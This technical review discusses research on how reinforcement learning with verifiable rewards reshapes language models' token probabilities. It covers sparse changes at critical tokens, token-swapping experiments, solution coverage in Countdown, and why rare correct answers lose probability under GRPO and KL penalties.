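Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, made this comparison for two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. One used DAPO, with clip-higher and no KL penalty. The other, from the SimpleRL project, used GRPO with stricter limits on change. Each trained model answered AIME problems, and the team then ran the base model over the same text and recorded how each model distributed probability over the next token. They measured the difference at each position with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

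$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}})$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln2\approx0.69$, when they have no token in common. If the base model splits 60–40 between two tokens and RL reverses the split, the divergence is only 0.02. Reversing a 72–28 split gives 0.10, and Meng and colleagues count any divergence above that as high.

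Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, changed the same base model at far more positions, so fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes.

These percentages are less surprising than they seem. In Wang and colleagues' measurements on a different model, half of all positions had almost no uncertainty, and most of those would be expected to stay the same under any theory. The percentages also come from comparing only the likeliest tokens, the ones that the sampler could draw. If the sampler could draw only one token, and it was the same token for both models, the divergence is exactly zero, even if the rest of the distribution changed. The changes were still sparse in estimates of the full distributions.

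On average, the models differed most at the start of a response, less in the middle and slightly more again near the end. Meng and colleagues link the early differences to the choice of approach and the late ones to the formatting of the answer. Individual responses varied widely, with large differences scattered throughout.

### Whether uncertainty marks the changed positions

The base model was confident at most positions where the models agreed, as the forking-token view predicts. But it was uncertain at some of them, so high entropy does not guarantee that RL will change a position.

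Reinforcement learning can also change the model's predictions at positions where the base model had low entropy. Under DAPO, the positions with high divergence included many where the base model had been confident. Under SimpleRL, they were more concentrated where it had been uncertain.

Clip-higher seems to explain part of this contrast. Meng and colleagues compared two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with upper clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28 (clip-higher). The run with the higher limit changed more positions, and the base model had been confident at a larger share of them. The largest changes were bigger in the run with the lower limit. Wang and colleagues also trained with clip-higher, so they tested the forking-token view in the setting where entropy is a less complete guide to which positions change.

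*It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the base model's entropy identifies the positions RL changes, without comparison to a trained model. Its method, ReasonMaxxer, takes a few hundred responses from the base model and trains only at high-entropy positions. The reported results match or exceed those of full RL on six mathematics benchmarks across three model families.

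If this holds up, it is good evidence that changing uncertain positions is enough to produce the gains. It does not show that RL changes only those positions, because ReasonMaxxer never trains on the others. Both findings could be right if DAPO's changes at confident positions add little to accuracy, or if different changes can produce the same result. A direct test would undo only DAPO's changes at confident positions and measure how much accuracy falls.

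The size of a change may not be the best guide to its importance. Qwen Pilot's *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* uses the signed change in a token's log-probability:

$$\Delta\log p=\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A signed measure of the change in a token's probability is positive for tokens that RL made more likely and negative for tokens it made less likely. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of the change. In token-replacement tests, the signed measure was better at finding the tokens that mattered for reasoning.

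### Swapping tokens between the models

A difference between the two models' distributions may not affect the answer, so Meng and colleagues tested its effect by inserting tokens from one model into the other's response during generation. In one experiment, the base model generates the response, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. After a set number of these interventions, the base model finishes alone. In the other, the trained model generates the response and the base model supplies the tokens where their distributions diverge.

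The table shows how many tokens had to be swapped to bring one model to roughly the other's accuracy. The counts leave out swaps that produced the same token. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over 32 responses per problem, each limited to 8,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Main writer | Tokens supplied by | Tokens swapped | Share of response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2 → over 25 |
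| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2 → over 44 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3 → over 14 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7 → under 4 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0 → over 33 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0 → under 4.5 |

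Swapping in enough of the trained model's tokens was bound to reproduce its gains, because replacing the base model's token at every position where the two differ would produce the trained model's output. The result is informative because few swaps were enough. Most of the base model's tokens could stay, so the gains must come from a minority of positions, which is the central claim of the forking-token view.

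That minority can still include many tokens. SimpleRL's gain on AIME 2024 needed one swap in about 26 tokens. DAPO's much larger gain needed one in about 13, or 280 in a typical response. Accuracy also rose gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on one or two decisive swaps.

The tokens that training changes are often ordinary words. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although the base and trained models agreed on most of its appearances. Accuracy collapsed when the base model's tokens replaced the trained model's, even though the replacements were mostly sensible and a human reader would often consider them equivalent. A position can therefore matter without looking like a fork in the reasoning, such as a choice between "So" and "Alternatively".

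Meng and colleagues also tried to use divergence to improve training, by multiplying each token's advantage by a weight that depended on how far its probability had just moved. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving more weight to tokens whose probability had moved further raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%, over three runs. Giving less weight to the same tokens raised it to 44.9%. They present the first result as support for the idea that a few tokens drive the improvement, but because the opposite weighting helped almost as much, the experiment offers little reason to concentrate training on those tokens.

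### Reordering tokens the base model already considered

At positions with high divergence, the trained model's most probable token usually ranked high in the base model too. It was the base model's most probable token about 30% of the time, and it was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Its probability in the base model was below 1% only about 5% of the time with DAPO and almost never with SimpleRL.

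For single tokens, RL mostly amplifies plausible alternatives. Meng and colleagues add that the rare exceptions may also matter, because the stronger DAPO model had more of them.

A response can be so improbable that the base model would never produce it, even if every token in it is plausible. If RL doubled the probability of the chosen token at 38 positions, the whole response would become $2^{38}$, or about 275 billion, times as likely. This number does not measure how hard the problem is for the base model, which might reach the same answer in other ways.

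### Choosing between patterns of reasoning

Small changes in wording could alter accuracy by leading the model into a different method. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, treat reasoning as two steps. The model first chooses a pattern $r$ for question $q$, then tries to reach the answer with it:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid q)=\sum_r\pi(r\mid q)\,P(\text{correct}\mid r,q)$$

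Suppose a model uses one pattern 25% of the time, with a success rate of 80%, and another 75% of the time, with a success rate of 40%. Its overall accuracy is 50%. If it switches entirely to the first pattern, its accuracy rises to 80%, although it has not become better at using either pattern.

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in simple number puzzles, long arithmetic expressions and problems adapted from the harder levels of MATH. They first fine-tuned the models to use the required format, then trained them with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They used another language model to sort the responses to the puzzles and MATH problems into patterns, and fixed rules to sort the responses to the arithmetic. To estimate a pattern's success rate, they gave a model the beginning of a response that followed the pattern and let it finish.

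After RL, the models used the more successful patterns more often. The success rates of individual patterns sometimes stayed about the same, most clearly in the number puzzles. A later version of the paper, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, presented at ICLR in 2026, calls these rates relatively stable and adds an analysis of single tokens. It concludes that RL mainly optimises a sparse set of critical tokens, and that this changes the mix of patterns. That conclusion agrees with the swapping experiments.

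In their simplified mathematical model, training converges on the pattern with the highest success rate, quickly if the model starts out strong and slowly if it does not. Real training does not always converge on the best pattern. One of the models in *Echo Chamber* settled on a style that was initially less accurate than another. Patterns can also become more accurate during RL, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions in ordinary language did in Shao and colleagues' runs. Selecting better patterns therefore explains part of the gain, but how much it explains has to be measured.

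### Access and execution in Countdown

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the variety of models' solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target with an arithmetic expression that uses each of three or four given numbers once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is $4\times7-9+5$ and another is $4\times9-7-5$. A program can list every solution to a puzzle, so they could identify valid solutions that a model never produced. Their measure is solution coverage, the share of all distinct valid solutions that appear in a set of samples.

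They grouped solutions by their "entrance", meaning the first number and the first operation. The two solutions above share the entrance "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through entrance $b$ is then

$$\pi_\theta(\text{solve via }b\mid x)=\underbrace{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}_{\text{access}}\times\underbrace{\pi_\theta(\text{valid completion}\mid x,b)}_{\text{execution}}$$

A solution can disappear because the model stops starting it (access) or because the model can no longer finish it (execution).

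Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also tested public checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from a GRPO run. The results below, in per cent, come from 320 samples per puzzle. The two runs used different prompts and puzzle sets, so results should only be compared within a run.

| Run and training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, untrained | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
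| PPO, step 25 | 0.5 | 41.6 | 18.9 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9 | 54.3 | 28.3 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose more than fivefold and coverage fell by two thirds. (The paper's text gives the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, which does not match its own figures.) But coverage had first risen from 9.7% to 33.7%, largely because the untrained model hardly ever gave an answer in the required format, and at step 275 it was still slightly higher than before training. Zhou and Li's evidence therefore concerns variety that the model gained early in RL and then lost.

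The PPO figures may exaggerate the loss of coverage, because Zhou and Li limited responses to 256 tokens in these tests but allowed 1,024 in training. At step 275, only 29% of responses contained a readable answer, and nearly all of those answers were correct. On the 33 puzzles that the model had solved at step 50 but not at step 275, none of the later responses had a readable answer. Some of them may have reached the token limit before giving one. The GRPO results are more reliable here, because that test allowed 1,024 tokens and 94% of the late responses had the right format, and coverage still fell by 43%.

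#### Where the probability shifted

To locate the loss, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by their program and measured each token's probability under an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, tokens before the first operation became less likely by an average of 4.50 nats each, about 16 times the 0.28 nats for later tokens. In the GRPO run, the figures were 8.08 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of about 11.

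The contrast is smaller when the shifts are summed over all tokens, because more tokens come after the first operation than before it. In the PPO run, the total shift was 8.5 nats before the operation and 3.1 nats after it, so nearly three quarters of the change came before it.

Some of this change may reflect how the program's text was laid out rather than the choice of the first number. Zhou and Li say that the largest shift falls on that number, but their breakdown by position puts the largest shift three tokens before the operation, and the token just before the operation shifted much less.

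#### Supplying an unused opening

A more direct test is to give the model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and let it continue with no hint about the rest. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model produced a valid solution with the chosen opening 1.8% of the time when it wasn't given that opening and 21.2% of the time when it was. Picking the remaining steps at random would succeed about 7% of the time.

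The model could therefore finish many solutions that it rarely began. But the 1.8% baseline looks artificially low. Without an opening, the model found a valid solution of any kind only 6.0% of the time in this set-up, against 28.5% in ordinary sampling. The opening may have helped partly by reversing this drop.

In the GRPO run, accuracy was normal without a supplied opening, which makes the comparison cleaner. Supplying an opening raised completion through that opening from 10.4% to 18.8% but lowered overall success from 43.4% to 35.4%. The unused openings still worked, but the model succeeded more often when it chose its own.

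How often the model can complete a solution from an opening it no longer uses depends on how common that opening used to be. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the PPO model used at least 5% of the time at step 50 and never in 320 samples at step 275. Given one of these openings, the step-275 model completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model (47.5%). In a broader set of 276 unused openings, the rate was only 8.7%.

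#### Where the accuracy came from

The paper's title fits the loss of variety better than the gain in accuracy. Let $a$ and $e$ be access and execution at step 50, and $a'$ and $e'$ the same quantities at step 275. The change in the chance of solving a puzzle through one entrance splits exactly into two parts:

$$a'e'-ae=(a'-a)\,\frac{e+e'}{2}+(e'-e)\,\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

The first part is the gain from choosing entrances differently, and the second is the gain from completing them more reliably. Across all entrances and puzzles, better choice accounted for 34.5% of the total gain and better execution for 65.5%.

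This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that selection is the main source of improvement. The difference may come from how the models were trained before RL. Zhou and Li's measure of execution includes giving an answer in the required format. On the puzzles that the PPO model could solve at both steps, the share of responses with a valid format rose from 33% to 75%. Chen and colleagues had taught their models the format before RL began, so this improvement would not appear in their results. The two studies also divide up responses differently, one by patterns and the other by entrances.

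#### Restoring the lost openings

Zhou and Li averaged the weights in layers 20 to 28 of the step-275 model with those from step 50. This raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1. Asking the model for a different method raised coverage by only 1.4 points. Forcing it to use a different first operation did not help, although bringing back openings should restore variety if the model has stopped using them.

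Averaging weights can affect every token, though, so its success does not show that the openings were responsible. Zhou and Li tested the openings more specifically by dividing a fixed budget of tokens evenly among the valid openings of each puzzle. At step 275, this gave 7.7 points more coverage than ordinary sampling with the same budget. At step 50, when the model still used a wide range of openings by itself, it made no difference. The method needs a program that already knows which openings work, so it is useful as a test but not as a way to solve new problems.

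### The first token

A mathematical response usually begins with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", which hardly constrains the solution. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested whether this word matters. On GSM8K, the most likely first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average probability of 0.653, and the 20th most likely had 0.000013. When they forced the model to begin with the most likely token and then let it continue normally, it was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% when it began with the 20th most likely.

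The model's preference among first words is thus a poor predictor of which will lead to a correct answer. The first word still affects what follows. When Kim and No removed the first token from each response and compared the rest, responses that had begun with a range of different words varied more in meaning.

Standard GRPO makes the most likely first token more dominant as training continues, because every token in a successful response gets credit. This sharpening does little for accuracy, which was 84.6% when Kim and No excluded the first token from the updates to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 84.5% with standard GRPO. RL can therefore substantially change the token probabilities at a position without that change improving accuracy.

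Their own method, REFT, picks four tokens at random from the 20 most likely first tokens and divides the group of responses equally among them. They also applied the same procedure to the second token and to the position with the highest entropy among the first 64 tokens. All versions trained on GSM8K with eight responses per problem (results in per cent):

| Where training adds variety | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
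|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 84.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| First token (REFT) | 86.3 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| Second token | 85.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 |
| Highest-entropy position | 85.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 |

REFT was ahead at every $k$, although its lead over GRPO at pass@64 was only about ten problems. The result suggests that the most uncertain position is not always the best place to explore. An unusual word there may interrupt a calculation, whereas the model can still use any method after almost any first word.

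Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is less confident at the first token than Kim and No suggest. A 65–35 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.65 nats, just below the 0.672 that Wang and colleagues used to define a forking token, so the first token may often be a borderline fork. It is distinctive because its probabilities are so weakly related to correctness, which cannot be seen from entropy alone.

### From short arithmetic to longer reasoning

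Countdown is an extreme case because only about 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain once the model has chosen an opening, so the opening has a large influence. A solution to a mathematics problem may continue for hundreds or thousands of tokens after its first calculation.

Zhou and Li looked for the same narrowing in larger models on six mathematics benchmarks. They could not list every valid solution, so they measured the entropy of the first calculation in each response. OLMo-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between pairs of responses (DPO), and finally RLVR.

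| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Entropy of first calculation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 37.9 | 75.4 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL | 51.0 | 76.0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 37.7 | 77.4 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SimpleRL | 54.6 | 77.4 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned | 44.7 | 78.1 | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after DPO | 50.8 | 78.4 | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after RLVR | 61.3 | 82.8 | 1.14 |

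Both Qwen models began their solutions in fewer ways after RL. In one GSM8K problem, a man ends up with 110 cookies, and the task is to find how many he baked the year before. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 64 responses. The SimpleRL model never did, and it set up the same kind of equation in 53 of its responses.

This narrowing did not reduce the share of problems the Qwen models could solve in 64 attempts. OLMo-3 lost only a little entropy during its RL stage and improved at both pass@1 and pass@64. The amount of narrowing therefore depends on how the model was trained beforehand or on the RL recipe, but this comparison is not enough to tell which.

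The probability shifts were also much smaller than in Countdown. When Zhou and Li scored solutions written by the 7-billion-parameter base model, they found that RL had lowered the likelihood of the early part more than that of the rest on every benchmark. The difference was 0.08 to 0.23 nats per token, compared with about 4.2 in the PPO run on Countdown. The tests differ, however, because a program wrote the Countdown solutions. The change was also spread over a broad early phase, with no jump at the first calculation.

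Openings that the model had stopped using after RL still worked in these longer solutions. Zhou and Li gave the SimpleRL model first calculations that the base model had used but the SimpleRL model had not produced in 64 attempts. From these, it reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500. The base model already had some success on these problems with ordinary step-by-step solutions, so the results provide little evidence about long searches with false starts. Even within Countdown, the late model's advantage in completing a solution was smaller when more of the calculation remained.

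The swapping experiments come closer to long reasoning, since the DAPO figures imply responses of roughly 3,600 tokens. The swaps began at the start of a response and stopped when they reached a set limit. Reaching DAPO's accuracy took 230 to 280 swaps, but a few should have been enough if the opening largely determined the outcome. In longer responses, therefore, the changes that matter must continue well beyond the opening.

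## Why likely correct answers gain more than rare ones

Work by He and colleagues showed that GRPO seldom raises the probability of rare correct proofs, but did not establish why. They suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Three other causes could produce the same pattern. The objective might be higher for a policy that concentrates on likely answers. The gradient of a softmax policy might raise the probability of likely answers more than that of rare ones, even if the objective weights them equally. Or rare answers might be missing from most batches, so training, which uses only sampled responses, would seldom reinforce them.

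### An objective that ignores how correct answers share the probability

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, start with the objective. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on a prompt is the total probability of the correct responses, a set they call $\mathcal Y^+$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y^+}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Any policy that puts all its probability on correct responses provably reaches the objective's maximum, $J=1$. A model that always writes the same correct proof therefore scores as well as one that chooses evenly among fifty. GRPO doesn't favour variety either, because it gives all the correct responses in a group the same advantage.

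Rewarding all correct answers equally allows a policy to collapse onto one of them but cannot cause it to. Raising the probability of every correct answer by the same factor would satisfy this objective just as well as raising only that of the most likely answer. The theorem also describes the end of training, when every response is correct, all advantages are zero and updates stop. Whatever narrows the policy must therefore act earlier, while the model still makes mistakes.

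The objective does favour methods that succeed more often. If one opening leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and another 75% of the time, expected reward is highest when the model always uses the first. Where pretraining has made reliable methods common, this preference would look like a bias towards likely answers, and it may explain some of the narrowing in mathematics. It cannot explain the bias in He and colleagues' toy problem with 128 actions, because each action there is either always correct or always wrong in a given state.

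### One update with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is correct and has probability 0.6, B is correct and has probability 0.1, and C is wrong and has probability 0.3. In this illustration, each answer has an independent logit, and the update uses exact averages instead of samples.

The average reward is 0.7, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.3 and C has −0.7. As in the earlier derivation of entropy change, the plain policy gradient changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi_aA_a$ and the natural gradient changes it by $\eta A_a$. One step with $\eta=1$ gives:

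| Answer | Probability before | Logit change, plain gradient | Probability after | Logit change, natural gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.600 | +0.18 | 0.675 | +0.30 | 0.740 |
| B (correct) | 0.100 | +0.03 | 0.097 | +0.30 | 0.123 |
| C (wrong) | 0.300 | −0.21 | 0.228 | −0.70 | 0.136 |

With the plain gradient, B is correct and its logit rises, but it loses probability because A's logit rises six times as much and the probabilities must sum to 1. The natural gradient keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's at 6 to 1. Both steps increase the same objective, so the difference comes from the factor $\pi_a$ in the plain gradient, which scales each answer's logit update by its current probability.

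To first order, a correct answer gains probability from the plain gradient only if

$$\pi_a>S_+-\frac{p}{1-p}\,S_-$$

where $p$ is the current accuracy, and $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and the wrong answers. In the example the threshold is $0.37-2.33\times0.09=0.16$, and B is below it. If three wrong answers with probability 0.1 each replaced C, the threshold would be 0.30. Rare correct answers therefore do worst when one correct answer dominates and the errors are scattered.

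Repeating the step makes the imbalance grow. With very small steps, each correct answer's logit $z_a$ rises at a rate proportional to $e^{z_a}$, so $e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}$ stays constant. If the starting logits are the log-probabilities, this difference is $1/0.1-1/0.6=8.33$. A's logit can then rise without limit, but B's can rise only from $\ln0.10$ to $\ln0.12$, however long training lasts.

| Accuracy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B |
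|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 6 |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7% | 11 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 33 |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 103 |

The softmax gradient can therefore produce the bias without sampling noise, clipping or an unusual optimiser. Most of the concentration happens late, when the model already solves the problem more than 90% of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-return objective itself. The natural-gradient column suggests that this explanation is too broad, because the natural-gradient step raises expected return just as well without changing the ratio. The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, still fits the gradient explanation, because dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome cancels the factor $\pi_a$. In the three-answer case, if the update treats the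 scaled rewards as constants, one plain-gradient step of size 1 gives probabilities of 0.559 for A, 0.253 for B and 0.187 for C. Further steps would bring A and B towards equal shares.

### What a KL penalty does to the target

Many training recipes add a KL penalty towards a reference model, and this changes which policy is best. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the optimum in closed form. Written for whole responses, it is

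$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta=1$ and the three answers above, the optimum is 0.740, 0.123 and 0.136, exactly where the natural-gradient step ended. A and B have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same amount and their ratio stays at 6 to 1 whatever the value of $\beta$.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this objective's target usually has a single dominant mode, a region of similar outputs that holds most of the probability. They attribute this to two common settings, weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards. Weak regularisation magnifies small differences in reward. At $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, if one response earns 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability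 to the other's grows about 12-fold. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's imbalance between responses, which can be enormous when they are long. If two correct responses of 400 tokens differ in log-probability by an average of 0.05 nats per token, one is about 485 million times as likely as the other, before and after training.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This appears to contradict the other paper, but the two use "mode collapse" to mean different things. The proof shows only that every answer keeps some probability, which can be negligible. At $\beta=0.04$, the wrong answer C would keep a probability of about 6 in a trillion.

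The conference version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that the objective induces a loss of diversity whichever algorithm optimises it. For correct answers with equal rewards, this explains why training adds no variety, but not why it reduces the variety already there. The target distribution keeps these answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model. It also makes every correct answer more probable, so a model that reached it would have a higher pass@k on every problem at every $k$. A trained model that falls below its base model at large $k$ has therefore not reached the target.

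Training could miss its target because the network cannot represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the natural target to be the base model restricted to its correct responses, and attributes collapse to cases where no setting of the parameters reproduces that target. The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which is an average over responses that the trained model produces. It penalises the model much more for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model than for no longer producing some correct ones. A model that cannot match the target can therefore concentrate on the responses most certain to be valid. A forward KL divergence, averaged over responses from the target, would instead favour covering more of the correct responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives a similar explanation and approximates the forward divergence within each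 group of samples.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the usual intuition behind these proposals. They find that the direction of the divergence matters less than the strength of the penalty and the size of rewards relative to reference probabilities. Their remedy, MARA, changes rewards slightly so that the target has several modes. Under the formula, an extra reward of only $\beta\ln6\approx0.07$ for B would make A and B equally likely at $\beta=0.04$.

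The bias doesn't require a KL penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model without one, and it still lost rare proofs. A stronger penalty preserved those proofs.

### Answers that never enter the batch

A group of 8 responses misses a correct answer of probability 0.01 about 92% of the time, and a group of 32 misses it about 72% of the time. If other answers gain in the meantime, the next group is even less likely to include it:

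| Probability of the answer | Missed by 8 samples | Missed by 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 72.5% |
| 0.005 | 96.1% | 85.2% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 96.8% |

Training often visits each problem only a few times. If an answer's probability stays at 0.01 over three visits, the chance that it is never sampled is about 79% with groups of 8 and about 38% with groups of 32.

Lochab and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which likely answers appear more often in the batch, receive more of the gradient and so appear more often still. For two correct answers, they give the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio as

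$$\mathbb E\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A^+K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

where $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct response and $K$ is the number of samples. This average drift is the softmax effect from the three-answer case, and it would remain with an unlimited number of samples. What limited sampling adds is chance.

Their toy experiment separates the two. It has 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and a policy with one logit per output. They trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with five runs from each of three starting points. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in every run. When all three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but it was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one.

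An exact gradient would have raised the probabilities of three equally likely outputs by the same amount, so chance must have created the first difference between them, which the gradient then enlarged. Sometimes one output did not take over completely. When the outputs started with mildly unequal probabilities, the remaining entropy among correct outputs was 32% of its maximum, roughly equivalent to an 89–11 split between two outputs.

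Lochab and colleagues compare this process to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball adds more balls of its colour. In a standard urn, the shares settle at random proportions and no colour disappears. Under the softmax gradient, however, an answer's growth rate increases with its probability, and this stronger feedback lets one answer take over.

Their proof also assumes that a correct answer always loses probability when it is not sampled in a batch, which is not always true. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if each answer has an independent logit, an unsampled answer's logit does not change. Its probability then falls if the sampled correct answers are more likely than the sampled wrong ones. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, penalising it raises the probability of every unsampled answer, including rare correct ones. The feedback loop is therefore strongest on problems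 the model already tends to get right.

The average reward of a small group is also an imprecise estimate of the model's true average. Garg and colleagues point out that it falls below the true average about half the time, which inflates the advantages and makes updates too aggressive. But if all correct responses earn the same reward, the inflation is the same for each one in the group, so it adds noise without favouring likely responses.

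Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine sampling with a KL penalty in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. In their model, training draws one set of responses from the base model, gives the correct ones a reward of 1, and treats every other response as earning 0, including correct ones it didn't draw. They prove that a more likely correct response has at least as high a chance of gaining probability as a less likely one, because it is more likely to be drawn. They call this selection bias.

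In the three-answer case, eight samples miss B 43% of the time. With $\beta=1$, B's probability rises from 0.100 to 0.123 if the samples include it and falls to 0.049 if they don't. With a weak penalty of $\beta=0.04$, a single miss would reduce B's probability to almost zero.

Gai and colleagues also describe a reinforcement bias, in which each correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had, even if training finds them all. Proportional gains leave the ratios among correct responses unchanged, as the closed-form optimum shows, although they say that this bias sharpens the distribution. Only the first of their two biases therefore makes likely correct answers gain relative to rare ones.

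Zhou and Li use the feedback argument to explain why some openings disappear in Countdown. Their PPO model could still solve 64% of the puzzles it had solved at step 50, but it produced only 31% of the individual solutions it had found then. They argue that an opening that does worse than average early on loses probability, and the model then samples it too rarely for that probability to recover. The opening may therefore have first lost probability because it succeeded less often, rather than because it was rare.

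### Shared weights and problems the model can no longer solve

Independent logits can explain why a model settles on one correct answer, but not why pass@k falls. Losing B does not lower pass@k if A is also correct. With independent logits, no GRPO batch could, to first order, lower the chance of solving a problem, because each batch raises the logits of sampled correct answers and lowers those of sampled wrong ones.

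Trained models do stop solving some problems they could solve before, such as the 24 test theorems in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment. The model never trained on those theorems, so the loss must have come from updates to shared weights during training on other theorems. The same applies to much of He and colleagues' evidence. The 800 theorems they examined filled the first 50 of about 600 batches (16 theorems each), and the comparison used the model from the end of the run, so most of the training that could have lowered the probabilities of their proofs was on other theorems.

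Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give an analysis that suggests how this could happen. They leave out clipping, the KL penalty and division by the standard deviation. Every token in a response then shares one advantage, so each response contributes a single direction $\psi_i$, the gradient of its log-probability. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, their formula simplifies to

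$$\hat g=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\big(\bar\psi_+-\bar\psi_-\big)$$

where $\bar\psi_+$ and $\bar\psi_-$ are the average directions of the correct and the wrong responses. The update moves the model towards the average correct response and away from the average wrong one. To first order, a given response gains probability only if its own direction overlaps more with the first average than with the second.

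A common type of proof gains probability from every similar correct proof in the batch, while an unusual proof gains only a little, from its own update. If the unusual proof also resembles the failed attempts, it can lose probability despite being correct. This could produce rank bias even with equal rewards and an ordinary optimiser, including among long responses that never repeat exactly. This is a conjecture, because none of these papers measured the overlaps for rare correct responses.

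Mishra and colleagues measured how many distinct directions the responses in a group contribute. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K, the effective rank was about 2 for groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses, although a group of 8 could have reached 7. ("Rank" here means the number of independent directions in a matrix and is unrelated to the ranking in rank bias.) Larger groups therefore improved the estimate of a few shared directions instead of adding a new direction for each response. This fits the conjecture, but the evidence comes from one model on easy problems whose solutions tend to look alike.

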